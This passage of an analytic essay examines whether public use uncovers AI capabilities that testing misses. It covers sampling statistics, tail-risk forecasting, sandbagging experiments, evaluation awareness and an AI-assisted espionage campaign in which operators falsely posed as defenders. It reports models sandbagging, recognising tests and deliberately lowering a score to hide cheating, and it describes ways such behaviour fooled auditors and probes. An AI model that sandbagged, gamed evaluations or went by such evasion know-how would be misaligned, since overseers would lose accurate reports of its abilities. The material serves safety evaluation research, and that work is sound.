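The formula requires independent answers, which large test sets rarely provide. Few teams can write 10,000 unrelated prompts. It is much easier to write a hundred and produce a hundred versions of each, but the versions share a topic and a level of difficulty, so if one fails, the others probably will too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. In one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have overstated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

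Medical surveys have the same problem. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, studied patients from 73 practices in and around Vermont. Patients at one practice tend to resemble each other because they live in the same area and see the same doctors. If all the patients at a practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would add no information.

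Survey researchers correct for this with a simple formula. If n prompts fall into themes with m paraphrases each, and r is the correlation between the results of two paraphrases on the same theme, the prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0, every prompt counts in full. When r is 1, only the number of themes counts.

In a hypothetical test with 100 themes, 100 paraphrases of each and r = 0.5, the 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 10,000 / 50.5, or 198, independent prompts. By the rule of three, p could still be as high as 1.5% after a clean record, rather than the 0.03% calculated from the raw count. Doubling the number of themes would double the effective number of prompts, while writing 1,000 paraphrases per theme instead of 100 would raise it only from 198 to just under 200.

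The value of 0.5 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Littenberg and MacLean found a median correlation of only 0.0185 among their patients' characteristics. With that value, the 10,000 prompts would be worth about 3,500 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports much higher correlations, between 0.50 and 0.93, when language models rated the same item ten times, so that ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones. Neither figure is for paraphrases of a test prompt. Kaur adds that the formula is meant for the uncertainty of an average and only approximates the chance of a clean record. Even so, correlated prompts are more likely to all miss together, so a tester who ignores the correlation will be too confident.

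The same correction applies to the public, because millions of people ask for help with the same kinds of email. This weakens the comparison of scale that makes premise 2 look strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users send a billion prompts on a million themes, with r = 0.5 as before. Those prompts are worth about two million independent ones. The public's lead over the testers shrinks from 100,000 times to 10,000 times, and the remaining lead comes entirely from covering more themes.

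### Requests that nobody tries

Some abilities may appear only in response to a kind of request that the testers' themes don't include. The chance p that one of the testers' prompts reveals such an ability is zero, so the chance of seeing it in n prompts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is also zero, however large n is. Suppose one real request in 100,000 is of that kind and half of those reveal the ability. Users would see it about 500 times in 100 million requests, while the testers would not see it even if they reworded their own prompts a billion times.

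Kaur argues more generally that a clean record on one mix of prompts sets no upper limit on the failure rate in another mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This finding is limited because the real questions came from ordinary use, and a test for misuse ought to look different from that. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

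The step-by-step prompts that improved GPT-3's answers long after its release show that a small change to a prompt can reveal an ability that earlier testing missed. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave arithmetic word problems to a later version of GPT-3. On one standard set, the model got 17.7% right, and 78.7% when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step". On a harder set of school problems, the same sentence raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model itself had not changed, and any tester could have typed the sentence.

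Most ways of rewording the problems would probably have left the score close to where it started, because the added sentence changes how the model goes about answering rather than how the question is phrased. A tester could have tried a thousand versions of each problem and still wrongly concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic. Such gaps can also close quickly. Once researchers had published the sentence, every later tester could add it to every prompt, and it was no longer something that only an unusual user would try.

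### One answer and ten thousand answers

The arithmetic so far has used a single value of p, but each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, investigated how often this chance is small but not zero. They took 313 harmful requests from a public test set, plainly worded with no tricks for getting past safeguards, and gave them to five models that anyone can download. For each request they collected one answer with the usual randomness switched off and 10,000 with it on. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

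| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who took one answer per request would have concluded that four of these models almost always refuse, and that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are equally safe, though those two end up ten points apart.

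The right-hand column may be somewhat too high. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and 10,000 answers give the judge many chances to make one. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests to a model that never gave any. But if the judge is about equally accurate on all five models, the result for Olmo-3-7B means that false alarms can't account for more than 17.9% of requests, so most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen can't be due to the judge's errors.

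To avoid collecting 10,000 answers to every request, Angell and colleagues also developed an estimate that needs fewer. They drew answers from a comparison model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the difference. If the comparison model gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. They could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have included no harmful ones about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which users of a closed model don't have. A developer can therefore use a few hundred answers to detect this kind of rare behaviour, which users would discover only by sending many thousands of requests.

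In the same study, Angell and colleagues tested ordinary rewording by having Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one extreme case, a request about spreading xenophobia, one of the new versions raised Phi-4's estimated chance from about one in a million to 19%. For 100 of the requests, they then drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to whichever of the 25 versions was most likely to get a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst version. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

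These results suggest that paraphrases are worth testing. If versions of one request can differ that much, r for this kind of test may be well below 0.5, and a developer who is testing safeguards should try many rewordings. But rewording only changes how likely the model is to refuse. All 25 versions of a request ask for the same thing, so none of them would bring out an ability that the original didn't require.

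### Forecasting the worst prompts

When prompts have different elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few prompts with high probabilities can account for nearly all of that chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast those high probabilities from a much smaller test.

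Their method relies on the tendency of the largest elicitation probability to rise along a predictable curve as the number of prompts grows. If that probability is 10 to the power of −k, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies k by about the same factor. In an invented example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million (k = 6) and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of one in 10,000 (k = 4), the factor is two-thirds. The probability should then be about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts (k ≈ 2.7) and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000 (k ≈ 1.8). A test that produces no harmful answers can therefore still give warning of one. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it.

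Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts could be used to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, a model wrote 100,000 prompts intended to draw out harmful information. When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

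Across all the settings, including tests with as few as 100 prompts, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which extrapolated from the typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have had a typical error of at least a factor of 3,000.

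Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they reassure a developer who should be worried. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer could allow for this by assuming the true risk is higher than the forecast, but errors of this size would require a wide margin.

In most of these experiments, the behaviour was a single fixed sentence containing harmful information, or one key word in it. A model assigns a probability to every possible sentence, so Jones and colleagues could calculate chances far too small to observe by sampling. In a smaller and more realistic check, they collected at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key word anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt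 would elicit the key word more than half the time.

All this assumes, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same distribution. They had one model write all the prompts for a subject from the same instructions, then divided them into a test set and a simulated deployment. But real attackers change their approach when something fails, and real users find new things to do with a model. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to extend to billions of prompts, but they have not tested it at that scale.

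Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with the same weakness, which is easier to see here. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests as a test and accurately predicted the worst risk in the other 70%. With 25 versions of each request, nearly every request must have had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that a test can predict the effect of new wordings, but leaves open whether it can do the same for new requests.

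Both studies also measure harmful answers, while the worry about cyberattacks is about skill. When a model that usually refuses gives harmful information one time in a thousand, a safeguard has failed, but the model already had the knowledge. Breaking into a network takes a long series of correct steps, and success depends on the scaffold and the computing budget as well as the prompt. No fixed sentence has a probability that could stand in for a successful attack, so a tester would have to run the attempts and couldn't calculate a tiny chance of success as Jones and colleagues did. Neither study shows whether the highest success rates on hacking tasks would follow the same curve.

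### Replaying old conversations

A developer that already has users can make its tests more representative by reusing their prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model from users who allow it, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next answer. If 20 in 100,000 of these answers show a given kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release.

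Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. A developer most needs to know whether a problem will get better or worse. They looked at problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release and that OpenAI's usual test also covered. That test consists of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. It predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the replayed conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

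OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts of exact rates were usually close too, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The one large miss was on how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

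Most of that error came from differences between the software used in the simulation and in the real product. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of changes in what users were asking, the largest error was only about 2.5-fold. Even when they used conversations from 2023 and 2024, from a public collection called WildChat, to forecast the behaviour of the 2025 and 2026 models, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent conversations. For misbehaviour that is fairly common and already on the developer's list, old requests are a good guide to new ones. This is evidence against premise 2 as a general rule, since a developer with enough old conversations can make attempts much like those its users will make.

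Like any other sample, the method can miss rare events. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate to account for this, which could extend the method to considerably rarer failures.

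That remedy works only if the old conversations contain requests that would reveal what the new model can do. People tend not to keep asking a model for things it can't do, so when a new model acquires an ability, the earlier record may hold very few such requests. Millions of conversations with a model that could not write web pages, for example, would probably have included very few requests like Shameem's. Williams and colleagues accept that even a corrected sample would be insufficient if a new model brings risks that old conversations don't reveal. Developers can therefore forecast some of the effects of scale before release, but not the effects of a kind of use that nobody has thought of.

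## Models that behave differently when tested

Models don't always respond to a tester as they would to anyone else, although the calculations about rare answers assume they do. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many models can now recognise a test.

A model that is good at hacking could still get a low score on a hacking test, and the remedy depends on the cause. The simplest cause is that the model refuses the task. A tester can usually see this in the transcript and correct for it by testing a version without the refusal training, which developers call a helpful-only model.

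A sandbagging model attempts a task but deliberately does it badly, and the transcript may look like one from a weaker model. A helpful-only version won't necessarily do better, because the original model never refused. Testers would have to train the model to do the task properly, or find internal signs that it was holding back.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It hides an ability only if the model responds by refusing or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) where it would have helped a real user. Awareness doesn't lower a score by itself, and people usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. If a model does refuse or sandbag, the remedy is a test that it can't tell apart from real use.

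Developers already correct for models refusing test questions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, refusals tend to lower the ordinary model's scores on biology tests, so the company also runs those tests on a helpful-only version.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Testers' success at uncovering hidden abilities in ordinary models is hard to measure because nobody knows which abilities are hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

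Further training on a few correct worked answers usually restored the lost ability. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single example often recovered most of the lost performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one field often restored the ability in other fields too, even when each field had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model supplied the examples, the score often stayed well below its full level, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude to bring out hacking skill.

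They also tried rewarding the model for right answers without showing it any examples. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model was right so rarely that there was little to reward. The same could happen with hacking. Testers can easily check whether an attack worked, but if the model fails every attempt on purpose, they have no successes to reward.

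In these experiments, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. In 2025 AISI and its partners ran a harder exercise, in which a team had to work out which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of a large Llama model that imitated a much smaller one unless a hidden cue was present. Cedar did badly on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

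The investigators, known as the blue team, had 160 person-hours to examine the five models without training them. They classified one correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from tossing a coin. They said they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two dishonest models. They suspected all three honest models, including a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

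The blue team had relied mainly on reading transcripts, with help from AI agents, and on trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like a small model's because the red team had trained it on a small model's answers. New prompts raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's. Probes, which measure signs of deception in a model's internal activity, pointed to Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to harmless double negatives, a habit the red team had given two of the models to set off the probes.

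In a second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. One correct example of a task was enough to restore Cedar's full performance on it, and the team caught Cedar. But the team's total rose only to two out of five, because it no longer flagged Oak, which it had correctly suspected in the first round. The team had run out of time to train any model on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers trained Oak on one example after the game, its score rose by 35 points.

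Other kinds of training were much less useful. Training the models not to refuse recovered nothing from either sandbagger. Examples of other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, so a team looking for a hidden hacking ability may have to train the model on hacking itself. The examples also came from a stronger model. Testers of the most capable model have no stronger one to supply examples, so they would need human experts, who may not be able to do the hardest tasks either.

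The game had only five models and one team, too few to give a reliable success rate. In an easier practice round, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model that started sandbagging by itself might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its plan in writing, or harder to catch if it resisted the training.

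The blue team's task was also harder than a release decision requires. A developer needs to know how well the model can hack. It can find out by training the model and testing it again, without determining whether the model was hiding anything. The main risk is overestimating the model's ability, which is safer than underestimating it when the ability is dangerous. The red team had hidden only 13 points of Oak's ability, so much of the 35-point gain was probably new skill. If the public can't train the model, its score after training may overstate what they could do with it.

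### What real models do

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and say which came from tests. The copies labelled nearly all the test transcripts correctly, often from crude clues such as exam-style questions. This doesn't show that the model thinks about being tested when nobody asks, so Williams and colleagues also counted how often its written reasoning dealt with how its work would be checked. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested, both in the text and in its internal activity, which the company translated into short English descriptions.

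| Model and measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: transcripts labelled as tests when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2: reasoning about checks, in tests of ability | 0.8–29% | 0.12% |
| GPT-5.2: reasoning about checks, in tests of conduct | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview: replies with signs of awareness, in tests of conduct | 7.6% | about 0.3% |

Mythos Preview mostly left its awareness of being tested unspoken. In one test, it offered crisis resources to a simulated bank customer who seemed suicidal. Its reply and written reasoning treated the customer as real, but when Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into text, the descriptions referred to a safety test. Someone reading only the model's own text would have missed this. The translation method is uncertain, since a second method agreed with it only weakly.

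Other models show the same pattern. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios in October 2025 because the model had so often recognised them as tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

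Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and so far the measured effects are modest. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals of awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, though its overall rate of bad conduct stayed below that of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on whether they appeared to be under observation. These results concern how models tend to behave, and they leave open how much awareness lowers scores on hacking tests. The GPT-5.2 figures suggest that models think about being tested less during hacking tests than during tests of their conduct.

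Models can also sandbag when researchers give them a reason. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming so that it would keep its abilities and could pursue a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced this behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when pushed to evade monitoring. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but it might never do so unprompted.

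The closest thing to an unprompted case of sandbagging comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious. In one, Mythos Preview had found the hidden answers to a machine-learning task and could have submitted almost perfect predictions, but it chose less accurate ones because a near-perfect score might look like cheating. Anthropic notes that the model was trying to hide its cheating rather than to seem less capable. But as in sandbagging, it lowered its score to influence what a reviewer would think.

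Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar review of 800 transcripts from biology and hacking tests, which found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. None of these reports describes a model hiding a dangerous ability without researchers setting it up to do so.

How reassuring this is depends mostly on whether the grader can recognise sandbagging. If it can, a sample of 800 transcripts is plenty, because a model has to sandbag often to hide an ability. One that holds back in 1% of its attempts still shows what it can do in the other 99%. But the blue team also used AI agents to read transcripts, and the agents found nothing suspicious in Cedar's.

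A model might hide harmful conduct, rather than an ability, by acting so rarely that testers would probably never see it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could do this by asking it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In three settings where the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts, when it should have done so about 40 times. So current models seem unable to exploit the difference in scale between testing and public use in this way, unless someone supplies the randomness or a method for producing it.

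### Comparing skills and replaying conversations

Evaluators can look for a hidden ability by comparing a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones. Hacking relies on ordinary programming, so a model that programs very well but hacks badly can be suspected of hiding its ability. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi argues that a model would find it very hard to disguise major sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) across many different tests with established baselines.

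This is convincing for large gaps but less so for small ones. The 13 points Oak hid could pass for ordinary unevenness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did better on one lab's hard hacking challenges than on its medium ones. Cedar avoided an uneven profile by doing badly at many things. A developer might notice that such a model was weak for its size, but that reasoning can go wrong, as it did when the blue team suspected the padded Llama, which really was as weak as it looked.

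Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models can identify a given test, which would help developers find the tests that most need fixing. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations to a new model avoids most of the clues that reveal a test, because the requests come from real users. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

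Replays work less well for new kinds of use, because old conversations may hold few requests that call for a new ability. Williams and colleagues found only one new kind of misbehaviour across the releases they studied, the browser-as-calculator habit. Replays would have revealed it before release, but it was fairly common and arose from ordinary requests. The main experiments also left out conversations with businesses and traffic from programmers who connect their own software to the model. Someone building a hacking scaffold would probably be one of those programmers.

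A replay normally produces only the model's next answer, whereas a network attack takes many steps. For longer tasks, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could use the original session and files, a judge could no longer tell its imitations from real responses. This could make long tests more realistic, though only for the kinds of tasks staff had already tried.

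### When a million users would help

If a model holds back only when it recognises a test, the ability should appear in real use once someone asks for it. This supports Amodei's argument to some extent, because users would find an ability that testers had missed. But wide use isn't necessary, because a company's own staff or a few trusted partners could also reveal the ability by giving the model real work. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company published the system card.

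A model that holds back in general is a problem for premise 3, which assumes that wide use supplies the attempts that testers missed. More users help only if one of them is likely to stumble on whatever brings the ability out. Oak solved more hacking puzzles when the descriptions of its tools had slightly unusual formatting. With thousands of programmers connecting their own tools, someone would probably have used that formatting by accident. Cedar's cue was a string of reserved symbols that ordinary users have no reason to enter, so a million people could have used the model and seen only mediocre performance. Training Cedar on a single correct example would have revealed the ability, but users would need the developer's permission to train a closed model.

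## What wide use has revealed

Premise 3 of Amodei's argument is that wide use supplies the attempts that testers missed and makes the results known. The most informative case so far is an espionage campaign that attackers ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run programs on their own. In September 2025, a model already on sale did much of the work of breaking into real organisations. About two weeks after detecting the campaign, Anthropic released a newer model with a test report suggesting that the newer model couldn't do such work.

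### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Human operators chose the targets and falsely told the model that the work was defensive security testing. The model surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in where it could and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

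Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter account, people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to decide whether to go from studying a system to attacking it. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that by a preliminary estimate, one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

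The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the model did, which isn't the same as how much it contributed to the result. Ten minutes spent choosing which break-in to authorise may matter more than an hour of scanning. The human share also doesn't seem to include building the custom software that divided up the work, tracked progress over several days and combined the results. The model sometimes reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

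Outsiders can't check most of this account, because the evidence is in Anthropic's records. CyberScoop reports that experts disagreed about the campaign, and that Anthropic said it could not disclose everything that pointed to China.

### What the testers already knew

Anthropic did not name the model the attackers used. It can't have been Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out on September 29, after the company detected the campaign. The most likely candidates are the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. If it was one of these, the attackers were using it within about one to four months of its release.

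Testers had described the Claude 4 models fairly accurately. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, published in July 2025, reported that Claude Opus 4 had become much better at finding weaknesses and carrying out multi-step attacks, but still had trouble sticking to a long plan when something unexpected happened. The attackers' scaffold made up for this by keeping track of the plan, and the operators made the most consequential decisions themselves.

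Anthropic also knew how much a scaffold of this kind could add to a model's capabilities. Its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that Claude could not attack a realistic network on its own, but that with tools built by security researchers it could reproduce something like a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

In June, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University described tests of six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Some tests gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that translated their plans into the exact commands needed to carry them out. Without it, the models failed almost completely, and the best result was a single stolen file. With it, models took over five of the networks completely and four partly. The networks had no active defences, and the researchers had built some of the tools for these scenarios,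 so the results didn't show that real networks would fall as easily.

Three months before the campaign, anyone could read that models that failed on their own might succeed with purpose-built software around them. Real use showed that a group of attackers had built such software and that it sometimes worked against defended organisations.

### The dispute over the system card

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* is more reassuring. It reports feedback from red-teamers suggesting that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Yet Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as or better than Opus 4.1 on almost every hacking test. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November, some readers concluded that the tests had understated what its models could do. If an older model could do 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign, Sonnet 4.5 presumably could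 too.

Others replied that the attack was not advanced. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. This is a fair point about the word "advanced", but the red-teamers also thought the model couldn't run "mostly-autonomous" operations, and a simple attack can still be autonomous. The simplicity is also not very comforting, because Anthropic concluded that the ability to hack increasingly comes from coordinating common tools rather than from technical innovation.

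The people who wrote the card may have known about the attack and decided that it didn't count as mostly autonomous. Anthropic detected the campaign before it published the card, and the ten-day investigation probably ended shortly before the card came out. But the card's chapter on hacking has nothing about the campaign, and Anthropic didn't say in its report on the campaign whether the red-teamers knew of it. If they knew, the card should have included it; otherwise, one part of the company had evidence against a judgement that another part was about to publish.

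The best defence of the card is that it was about a harder kind of attack. Anthropic wrote that its tests focused on abilities relevant to "very large scale and possibly catastrophic consequences". It also referred to "end-to-end" operations, and an attack that stops several times for human approval doesn't quite fit that description. Four days after the release, Anthropic also acknowledged in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that research and experience had shown its models were useful for attacks.

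This defence is only partly convincing. In November, Anthropic said the model had carried out the operations "largely autonomously", which is hard to distinguish from "mostly autonomous". In the card, Anthropic also listed help for the most skilled groups, including states, among the dangers, and noted that a model might be of real help to such groups while producing only a small part of an attack. In the campaign, the model did most of the tactical work for a state-sponsored group, though the result was far from a catastrophe.

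The test scores are easier to reconcile with the campaign than the red-teamers' judgement is. Sonnet 4.5 captured something valuable on some of the simulated networks, while no model captured anything on five others. Anthropic took those five failures as a sign of a critical gap in the model's ability to run an attack from start to finish. But the attackers also failed against most of their targets. If "a handful" means about four out of 30, they succeeded roughly one time in eight. At that rate, five attempts, the number Anthropic used, would all fail about half the time. The comparison is rough, because five attempts on one network are not like attempts on five different organisations. Still, it shows why failure on some networks is weak reassurance when an attacker can try many targets and needs to breach only a few.

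Anthropic also warned in the card that larger token budgets, better scaffolds and repeated attempts might already add up to a "sizable overhang" of ability that existing tests did not fully capture. That warning has proved more accurate than the red-teamers' judgement. The card's conclusion would have been sounder if it had specified the kind of attacker, for example by saying that the model could not run such an operation with standard tools and no outside help.

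### Whether more testing would have found it

More tests of the same kind might have turned some failures into successes, but they probably wouldn't have revealed what the attackers achieved. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic replaced the Incalmo toolkit with a command line on a computer with standard security tools, because the models had improved enough to manage without the toolkit. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a model can do alone, but a poor way to find out what a well-funded group could do after weeks of building software around it.

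Other tests in the card had a similar limit. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes more capture-the-flag puzzles. Evaluators would have learned little from hundreds more of these about whether the model could be used in a campaign against 30 organisations at once.

A different kind of test could have done better. The Carnegie Mellon experiment had already shown how a purpose-built scaffold affected models older than Sonnet 4.5. A developer could have repeated it with each new model, using skilled engineers and networks with working defences.

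Continued testing closed part of the gap. In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 could carry out a simulated version of the 2017 Equifax breach using only standard tools. Earlier models had needed a custom toolkit, Incalmo, to have much success on such networks. Anthropic learned this from its own experiments rather than from attackers.

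The campaign also exposed a problem with safeguards, separate from ability, because its operators claimed to be defenders. In one of the card's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 safely handled 89.3% of 150 forbidden coding requests, and Sonnet 4.5 safely handled 98.7%. Another test measured how often models helped with legitimate defensive work, such as writing a report on a malicious program. Without extra instructions, Sonnet 4 helped in 54% of these cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 87%. That improvement helps defenders, but it might also help attackers who pretend to be defenders. A test made up of openly malicious requests can't measure how well this lie works, however many requests it contains.

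### Discoveries by other outsiders

Others also found in 2025 that models could do more hacking than was apparent from using them in a chat window. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Their software resembled the framework in the Anthropic case. The start-up XBOW built an AI tool for finding security flaws that topped the rankings at companies such as HackerOne, which run programs that pay people to report them.

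A third example is a Stanford study that Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, cited at the congressional hearing where Graham testified. In the study, an AI agent did better than nine out of ten professional testers on a live network, and about 82% of the flaws it reported were real.

These results seem surprising given Anthropic's assessment in March 2025, which put Claude at roughly the level of an undergraduate in hacking puzzles. Part of the difference is probably due to better models released during the year. If only the newer models have an ability, testers of an older model didn't miss it, but headlines about what "AI" can now do rarely make this distinction. Live networks and real software are also different tests from puzzles, so the results don't necessarily contradict the earlier assessment.

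In each of these cases, specialists with their own software made the discovery. They needed access to a model, but they didn't need a million other people to be using it. They also had good reasons to announce their findings, since academics gain from publishing and a start-up gains customers by topping a public ranking. The second half of premise 3, that wide use makes the results known, holds well for people like these.

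### Skill, variety and numbers

Having many users does little to reveal a capability when hardly any of them attempt the task that requires it. Suppose 100 million people use a model, one in 100,000 of them seriously tries to attack a computer network with it, and one in 50 of those has the skill and patience to build a good scaffold. That leaves 20 people. If the model gains another 100 million users who want help with emails, the number stays at 20. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a developer could match the public's useful attempts by hiring a few dozen experts.

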